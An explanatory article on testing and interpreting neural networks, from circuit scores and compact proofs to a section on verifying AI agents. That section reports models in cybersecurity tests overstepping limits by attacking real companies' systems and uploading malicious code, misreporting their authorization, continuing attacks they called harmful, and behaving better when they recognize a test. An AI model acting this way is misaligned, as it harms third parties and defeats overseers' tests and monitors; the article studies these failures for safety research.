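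Ablation affected familiar strings much less than new ones, lowering accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average. The size of this effect was only weakly correlated (0.24) with the effect on new strings. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. A researcher who tested these models only on familiar strings could easily conclude that the attention patterns didn't matter.

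In a second experiment, 79 language models learned to turn statements into questions. For "My cat who doesn't purr does sleep", one rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front ("Doesn't my cat who purr does sleep?") and the other moves the main one ("Does my cat who doesn't purr sleep?"). The training sentences fitted both rules. An attention pattern on familiar sentences again predicted which rule a model would use on new ones, with a score of 0.76, but ablating the heads with that pattern changed almost nothing in either direction. Li and colleagues therefore present the earlier reversal as proof that such cases exist, rather than as a general result.

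### Predicting individual errors

In a larger model, by contrast, causal information improved predictions. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer wrongly after a change to its inputs. One of their five tasks was to complete sentences such as "When Tom and Ana sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the answer is "Ana".

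Their best method assumes that researchers have already found a variable the model uses to solve the task, in this case whether the answer is the first or the second name. For each new sentence, the method copies the model's internal value of this variable into several runs on sentences that the model completed correctly. If the copied value makes those runs choose the name in the correct position, the method predicts that the model will complete the new sentence correctly.

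The table compares this method with the model's confidence and with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognize correct answers from the hidden state at the last word of the prompt. Each score is again the chance of ranking a correct case above an incorrect one. The confidence column gives the best score among several versions of the confidence measure.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Copying the causal variable |
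|---|---|---|---|
| Price questions, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Choosing a name, new language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, added distraction | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following instructions, longer prompts | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Copying the causal variable worked best on 8 of the 10 changes tested. On the price questions, the probe had scored 0.96 before the currency changed, so it had evidently relied on features that didn't carry over to the new format. A probe that read the causal variable scored 0.69 on the new format, only slightly better than the first probe. The method's advantage on these questions therefore came mostly from testing what the variable does, rather than from locating it.

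Huang and colleagues found that some early representations had strong causal effects, with very high interchange accuracy, but were poor at predicting the model's errors. They suggest that the model computes these representations equally well whether its final answer is right or wrong.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict errors on individual inputs, using a method that runs the model on each input. Li and colleagues predict a model's general rule before the model has processed any new string. A side effect of learning can help identify which rule a model learned, even if the variable the model actually uses better predicts whether it will succeed on one input. *Inside-Out* extends the use of internal evidence to vision transformers, using circuits to choose between models before deployment and to monitor them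 afterwards, both without labelled data.

### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

All of this assumes that researchers can recognize a good circuit. The standard score replaces every signal from outside the circuit and measures how much the output changes:

$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{full}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the full network and the circuit $S$ give to each possible output, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. A circuit whose probabilities match the full network's exactly scores 0, and worse matches have more negative scores. Researchers usually call this score faithfulness, although it compares outputs rather than the steps that produce them.

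In October, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether the better of two circuits of the same size also gets the better score. They judged each circuit by how often it gave the full network's answer on 100 new prompts (or, in one task, a correct answer). Among circuits that four automated methods had found in pretrained language models, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

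Those figures are for the mildest test, in which the outside signals come from other prompts. In that test, the wrongly preferred circuits were only about one or two percentage points worse on average. One point is one prompt out of 100, so chance probably explains some of the reversals. The score is also based on whole probability distributions, while the test on new prompts is based only on the answers, so their results can reasonably differ.

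The errors were more serious when the researchers replaced the outside signals with zeros. Choosing by score was then wrong in 38% to 44% of pairs, and for one method the loss averaged almost 12 points. In a benchmark with known mechanisms, the researchers also altered circuits by swapping some of the correct parts for others. On one task, an altered circuit ranked above the known one by score in 72% of comparisons, although these altered circuits were on average 61 points worse.

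Geng and colleagues attribute the problem largely to running the circuit under unnatural conditions. Suppose a neuron in the circuit computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 5)$, where $b$ comes from outside the circuit and is normally about 5, so the neuron passes on $a$. If the test sets $b$ to zero, the neuron outputs zero for every $a$ below 5. A worse circuit without this neuron might get a better score.

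To check this explanation, the researchers took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly on two sets of prompts and restored some of the original outside signals. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. They tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, but counted a correction only if the same set also worked on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough. However, their measure of which circuit is better also replaces outside signals, so it doesn't show how the circuits behave under normal conditions either.

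### Circuits that survive changes to the data

A circuit can also depend on the particular examples used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee against small changes to those examples. Its method deletes each example with probability $p$, runs any circuit-finding algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs select it (this $\tau$ is a threshold, not the mapping above) and excludes it if more than that share leave it out. Otherwise, the component is undecided and also stays out of the final circuit.

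No set of up to $r$ additions, removals or substitutions in the data can overturn a certified decision, with 99.9% confidence, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

The formula comes from counting votes. With $p = 0.6$, a changed example is absent from 60% of the runs, so it can affect at most 40% of the votes. A component that had 95% of the votes would keep at least 55%, which is still a majority. Two changes could affect 64% of the votes, so they might reverse the decision. These settings, the default for the image experiments, therefore guarantee stability against only one change. Larger datasets allow stronger guarantees, up to 59 changes in the paper's experiments.

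In GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits for three language tasks were as accurate as ordinary ones but had 38% to 75% fewer connections. On images, certified circuits were also more accurate than ordinary ones. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, they identified the right object 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full network.

That last comparison calls for caution. Anani and colleagues test the circuit for each type of object only on pictures of that object, so a circuit biased towards answering "crocodile" would do well on crocodiles. A circuit that is right where the full network is usually wrong may be useful, but it doesn't reproduce the network's behaviour. The guarantee also covers only stability, not correctness. If every crocodile in the dataset is next to water, a circuit that detects water could still be stable.

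### Do two networks share an interpretation?

In March 2026, Sun and Toneva proposed a way to compare two networks without first describing either one's algorithm. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour. They then check whether each network's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. After $n$ rounds with two comparisons each, the score is

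$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|,$$

where $s$ is the number of times a network was at least as close to its own variant. If the networks share an interpretation, each comparison should be like a coin toss, so $s$ is about $n$ and the score is near 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, $s$ is $2n$ and the score is 0.

Closeness here means how well a linear transformation can turn one set of hidden states into the other. Networks that store the same variables therefore count as similar even if the scale or rotation differs. Such differences made it hard to compare the trained search networks with the compiled ones.

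Sun and Toneva tested the method on six hand-written algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its items. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, with different architectures and weights. Networks implementing the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how closely related two algorithms are.

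They then compared language models on the task of choosing the right name. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in one family also share training data and a general design, which could also make their hidden states similar. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva couldn't fully explain why.

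For these language models, the method also needed a known circuit to decide which parts were safe to alter, so any error in finding that circuit carries over into the comparison. If the method proves reliable, researchers could analyse a small model and apply the results to a larger one with the same interpretation.

### Explanation and prediction

Li and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should judge their findings by whether they predict behaviour on new inputs, not only by whether an intervention has the expected effect. They note that geneticists learn a great deal from correlations between genes and traits, and that editing a single gene can disrupt unrelated processes. The circuit scores show that ablation has a similar weakness, because removing one part changes the conditions in which all the others operate.

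But prediction by correlation needs many comparable models whose behaviour on the new inputs is already known. Li and colleagues had hundreds, and they knew in advance which two rules to distinguish. A developer usually has one model and no list of candidate rules. Correlation is also a poor guide to repairing a model. Models with sign-matching heads tend to nest, but strengthening those heads would probably make a model nest less.

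A causal explanation applies to a single model and identifies what to change. The best ones also predict failures that nobody has observed yet. For example, the formula for the breadth-first search shortcut predicted failures on nodes that are easy to reach but far away.

The two standards are therefore most useful together. Interchange tests can rule out many algorithms that give the right answers, and new inputs can separate some of those that remain. In the three-neuron example, the input 5 and 2 rules out "return the second number". Someone still has to think of such an input, unless the network is small enough for a proof to cover every input.

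## Verifying safety-relevant behaviour

Finding a revealing input is harder when the network is a large language model and the behaviour in question is a matter of safety. Take an AI agent, a model that uses tools and works through long tasks on its own. Suppose that in every test it declines to touch systems it has no permission to use. It might keep track of what it has permission to do. Or it might have learned what safety tests look like, and be careful only when a task resembles one. Both rules fit the tests, much as counting and nesting both fitted the training strings in the bracket study:

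| Situation | Agent that tracks authorization | Agent that recognizes tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test, permitted system | proceeds | proceeds |
| Test, forbidden system | declines | declines |
| Real work, forbidden system | declines | proceeds |

### From tests to deployment

A developer who releases this agent because it passed its tests is relying on an argument like this:

1. The agent stayed within its authorization in the tests.
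2. It did so because it tracks authorization.
3. The same mechanism will work the same way in real use.

Even a claim about test results depends on what the testers scored. The BFS networks that marked nodes too early still produced the right final marks. Likewise, an agent could read a file without permission and still finish its task correctly, and a test that scores only the finished task would pass it.

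The number of tests matters too. If the agent breaks the rule with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$, so $n$ clean runs rule out only failure rates above about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be 1%, or 1,000 failures in 100,000 uses, even if those uses are exactly like the tests.

A perfect test score doesn't show that a network executes the intended algorithm. One network scored 100% on reachability by using a distance to determine the answer. An agent's own explanation is also limited evidence, because language models often write invalid steps before correct answers. Interventions provide better evidence, but several explanations can fit the same results.

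Even if the agent does track authorization, it could stop doing so in a task longer or stranger than any in the tests. For example, an agent that respects its limits for 50 steps might lose track of them after 1,000. The BFS floods also usually started only after a run of correct steps.

### Agents that left their assigned targets

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents similar to this example, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find hidden data on a fictional company's machine and was told it had no internet access. A configuration error had left the internet open, and none of the instructions specified which systems were in scope.

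One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It wrote that the company was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise. To find out what its behaviour depended on, the researchers edited the transcript shortly before key actions and ran the model again from there:

| Added to the transcript | Runs that acted on the real system |
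|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A banner saying that access is not permitted | 23% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining actions after the banner only read data. So the model's behaviour depended on authorization, and hardly at all on how real the company looked. But the model raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of the reruns. When asked whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorization, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it did not.

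These results fit a rule like "proceed unless something forbids it", whereas a developer would presumably want "proceed only with permission". The two rules lead to the same behaviour in any test that states its limits clearly, but to different behaviour when nobody has mentioned the limits.

Claude Mythos 5 behaved worse, uploading a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software while repeatedly writing that the internet it was using was simulated. In July, Anthropic reported the first three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and took such statements as evidence that the models believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that conclusion and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said.

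The researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the network was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took out-of-scope actions stayed at about 45%. Changing the model's stated view of its surroundings thus had little effect on what it did next. Only a line unambiguously identifying the host as live on the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of runs.

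Mythos 5 could also interpret the evidence correctly. When the researchers showed each piece of output on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified such evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. A test of whether the model can recognize a real system would therefore have wrongly suggested that it would do so during a task.

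Reminders of the task's scope wore off quickly. When a reminder was the last thing in the transcript, the model stopped 90% of the time. This fell to 55% after one turn of its own work and 40% after three. It never stopped without a reminder. The decline loosely resembles the drift behind the BFS floods, but Anthropic didn't identify an internal cause.

The researchers also used a tool that turns the model's internal activity into written descriptions. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real. These descriptions can contain fabricated details, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully match its internal state. Nobody has a ready-made mapping for "believes the system is real" like the one for BFS's "reached" bit.

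### Saying it is harmful and doing it anyway

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in its own tests. Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project.

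*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated that run in a simulation. During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted as many as 16 pieces of evidence into this summary that the developer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

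After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said attacking would do harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and the gap was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the developer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they couldn't test this without details of the training.

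An agent's correct answers about authorization are therefore poor evidence that authorization controls its actions. Some graph networks had a similar split between their predicted hints and their final answers, but it is unknown whether Mythos 5 has anything like it internally.

### Tests that the model can recognize

All of these reruns were simulations, which newer models increasingly recognize. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it suspected a simulation too often for its results to be informative. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often recognize a test.

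In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored out of 10 how far the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that treating it as a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in November 2026 figures, Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models.

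Recognition by itself does no harm to a test. What matters is whether the model then behaves differently. Let $v_T$ be the rate of violations when the model thinks it is in a test and $v_R$ the rate when it doesn't, and let $q$ be the share of situations that it takes for tests. If nothing else differs between tests and real use,

$$\text{rate in use} - \text{rate in tests} = (q_{\text{tests}} - q_{\text{use}})(v_R - v_T).$$

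If a model behaves the same whether or not it recognizes a test, then $v_R = v_T$ and the gap is zero, however often it recognizes tests. cheema calls this property evaluation invariance, and objects that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little idea of how much, or in which direction, recognizing a test changes the model's behaviour.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports one rough measurement for a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. The model was run in an environment built to tempt models into cheating, with and without a single added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment,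 and peralice calls it very tentative.

Suppose a model's violation rate is 7% on tasks it classifies as tests and 34% on all others, and that it classifies 90% of tests and 10% of real tasks as tests. Testers would measure a violation rate of 9.7%, but the rate in use would be 31.3%. Running more tests of the same kind would only estimate the 9.7% more precisely.

Graph networks also fail when the inputs change, but nothing in a BFS network's training would teach it to behave differently because it was being tested. A language model can detect the distribution shift between testing and use, and act on it. Making the tests harder or more varied may also make them easier for the model to recognize.

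The effect can also make a model look worse. In a simulated version of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that something about the situation was fake. Believing that a situation is only a simulation seems to make a model more likely to act harmfully, so a test could overstate the danger. Harmful actions seem less likely when the model thinks someone is checking whether it behaves well, and Järviniemi and colleagues report that this belief generally led models not to attack.

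That makes it hard to interpret the better results of newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether to credit better training or more awareness of being in a test. Both may have contributed. Anthropic has some direct evidence that training helped. It trained another version from a checkpoint partway through Mythos 5's training, with more tasks that reward stopping at a legitimate obstacle. On a scale of 1 (best) to 10, biased reasoning averaged 2.8 in that version and 4.1 in the released model. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the incident with Opus 5.5, which did not attack. After reading the transcripts, they think part of its improvement may come from greater awareness that it was being evaluated.

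The same doubt applies to other tests in which models behaved well. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognized the evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated, and Mythos 5 has written this when its surroundings were real.

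### How far the comparison with algorithms goes

Verifying an agent is in some ways harder than verifying a network that sorts or searches, because there is no reference algorithm for honesty or for staying within one's authorization. Nobody can write out the correct internal state at each step of a negotiation to use as a training hint, or run a program that checks each step. Even the right output can be a matter of judgment. Anthropic writes that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of its reasoning.

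The inputs are also open-ended. A tester of BFS has a fairly short list of graph properties to vary, such as size, depth, density and edge weights, but no such list exists for an agent's tasks. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Its earlier evaluations had also found only a small difference between two versions of Mythos 5, one trained with early versions of the tasks about legitimate obstacles and one without. The company released the version trained without them and now considers that a mistake.

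In other ways, safety requirements are easier to meet. A BFS network has to get every pointer right, but an agent can meet a safety requirement by stopping. When Anthropic told an internal research model from one of the incidents that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. Developers can often tolerate an agent that sometimes stops too early.

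Safety may also require only that the outputs have a certain property, whatever mechanism produces them. If the requirement is that no command reaches a machine outside a fixed list, a small program between the agent and the computer network can enforce it, whatever the agent's reasons. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Controls like these work only for requirements that someone can write down, and a program can't easily check, for example, whether an agent has misled a customer.

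Developers can also watch an agent while it works, usually with another model that reads its actions and written reasoning. The reasoning doesn't always help. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the model's reasoning and about 50% when given only the rest of the transcript. But with the internal research model, the same monitor relied on the reasoning to notice the harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

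Large models also train on far more varied data than the small networks did, and more variety rules out more substitutes. For example, including a few dense chains among the training graphs stopped the BFS floods. Broad training probably also removes many crude shortcuts for authorization.

But even a huge training set can lack variety in the one respect that matters. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain. During such training, that assumption is almost always correct. The BFS shortcut arose in the same way, because the hand-picked training paths were all short. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement-learning episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. This became less common during training. The link between this behaviour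 and the simulated training environments remains a hypothesis, and Anthropic didn't find a definite root cause.

### What a compact proof is

A proof about a network can cover every possible input, including ones that nobody thought to test. Running a small network on every input can prove something about it, but the number of inputs soon becomes too large. A compact proof replaces most of those runs with reasoning about how the network works.

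An idealized network with one layer of attention shows the difference. Its task is to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, for which there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Suppose the attention on a number $n$ is proportional to $e^{sn}$, and the network outputs the number with the most attention in total. In the worst case for the largest number, $m$, the other three are all $m-1$. The share of attention on $m$ is then

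$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + 3},$$

and in every other case it is at least this much. The share is above one half whenever $s$ is greater than $\ln 3$, about 1.1. If $s$ is 3, the share is at least 0.87, so one line of algebra proves that the network is right on all 16.8 million lists.

If $s$ is 1, the worst-case share is 0.48. On [4, 4, 5, 4], the three 4s together get more attention than the 5, and the network answers 4. Only 252 lists have this form, about one in 67,000. A test on 10,000 random lists would have an 86% chance of missing them all, whereas the attempted proof identifies them directly.

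*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) develops proofs like this for trained transformers with one attention layer, on the same kind of task. Trained weights are less regular than $e^{sn}$, so the proofs usually guarantee a minimum accuracy rather than perfect accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $E$, and computes a worst-case bound $V(\theta, E)$ on accuracy. A good bound is close to the true accuracy and takes little computation.

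This offers a way to grade an explanation. If researchers claim that a network finds the maximum by attending to the largest number, a verifier can rely on that claim only to the extent that the weights support it. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding gave shorter proofs and that better explanations gave tighter bounds. A plausible explanation that the weights don't support would give a poor bound. This standard is stricter than the usual circuit scores, which can be higher for the worse of two circuits.

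The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Besides its main pattern, each part of a trained network contains small irregularities with no apparent meaning. A worst-case proof must assume that they all shift the result in the harmful direction. If each of ten parts could shift a score by 0.05, the proof must allow for a shift of 0.5, although the irregularities would mostly cancel out on real inputs. In a deeper network, this allowance can grow until the bound is useless. Gross and colleagues also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about what attention copies to the output, and their proofs gave no new insight into the networks. They suggest settling for estimates that hold in the typical case.

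### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on estimates of this kind. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but it has not succeeded with one that has 432, despite substantial effort.

ARC counts an explanation as successful if it leads to a good estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights, without sample runs. The practical standard is that the estimate should be at least as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. The other standard, surprise accounting, measures in bits how many coincidences the explanation had to check and how surprising the network's accuracy remains afterwards, then adds the two. ARC considers a network fully understood when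 this total is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select it.

The smallest case in ARC's study has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, $x_0$ and then $x_1$, and must give the position of the second-largest, which here is just the smaller. ARC built a perfect version by hand. After the first number, its two neurons hold $\text{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x_0)$. After the second, they hold

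$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1),$$

and the scores for the two positions are $x_1 - x_0$ and $x_0 - x_1$. For 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained version does nearly the same thing, but in some regions it weights the two numbers slightly differently, by about one part in 2,048, so it goes wrong only when they are almost equal. From this, ARC needed only a handful of operations to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The analysis required about 40 bits of checks: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients, and 22 for the near-equality in two regions. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimization in training.

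Going through the regions one by one doesn't scale, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, which reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to keep the analysis manageable, and the analysis was then about as efficient as sampling.

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do. They track running maxima, some with one item left out, which helps find the second-largest number. In [2, 5, 4, 3, 1], for example, the maximum without the 5 is 4. ARC used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to parts of the hand-built network. ARC would consider an estimate for the 432-parameter network that is as efficient as sampling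 a major breakthrough.

A plausible algorithm, a partial circuit and a working hand-built copy were together not enough to explain why a network with 432 parameters is right 95.3% of the time, and language models have billions of parameters. The proofs for graph networks got further because the networks' designers had made them easy to check, either by using an architecture that matched Bellman-Ford or by limiting the network to a few discrete states that a program could list.

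Proving that an agent behaves safely is also difficult because a proof needs an exact statement to prove. "The output is the largest of the four numbers" is already exact, but "the agent stays within its authorization" can't be proved until someone defines authorization for every situation the agent might meet. The most promising use of ARC's approach may be the more modest one of estimating the probability of rare failures from a network's weights, which ARC names as one of its main applications. This would be valuable because sampling is so inefficient at finding rare failures.

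### Which check catches which failure

The table compares five kinds of check. Output tests score final results on familiar kinds of input, and shifted tests score them on deliberately different kinds. Step checks examine intermediate states, actions or written steps. Interventions change something inside the network or in the text it is using. Nobody has run every check on every failure, so some entries are judgments based on how the failure works.

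| Failure | Output tests | Shifted tests | Step checks | Interventions | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network reads reachability off the distance | Miss it | Catch it with long edges, but missed it on larger graphs | Miss it when paths are short | Catch it | An attempt would fail and expose the cut-off |
| A BFS network marks nodes too early | Miss it | Catch it on graphs that are deep and dense | Catch it on the same graphs | Catch it | Impractical unless the network has few states |
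| A network sorts the list before the algorithm would | Miss it | Lower scores, but no sign of the cause | Catch it | Not tried | Not tried |
| A model gives right answers after invalid traces | Miss it | Miss it if they score only answers | Catch it | Could show whether the answer depends on the trace | Not tried |
| A transformer counts brackets and ignores nesting | Miss it | Catch it | No written steps to check | Unreliable on familiar strings | Not tried |
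| The 10-parameter network confuses nearly equal numbers | Need tens of thousands of samples | Catch it with near-ties | Not tried | Not needed | Weight analysis gives the error rate |
| Mythos 5 discounts signs that a system is real | Missed it before release | Catch it when signals are mixed and no permitted solution exists | Depend on whether the monitor trusts the written reasoning | Catch it | Out of reach |
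| An agent respects limits only in tests it recognizes | Miss it | Catch it only if the new tests go unrecognized | Catch it only if the agent writes down its suspicion | Can measure the effect of telling it that it is in a test | Out of reach |
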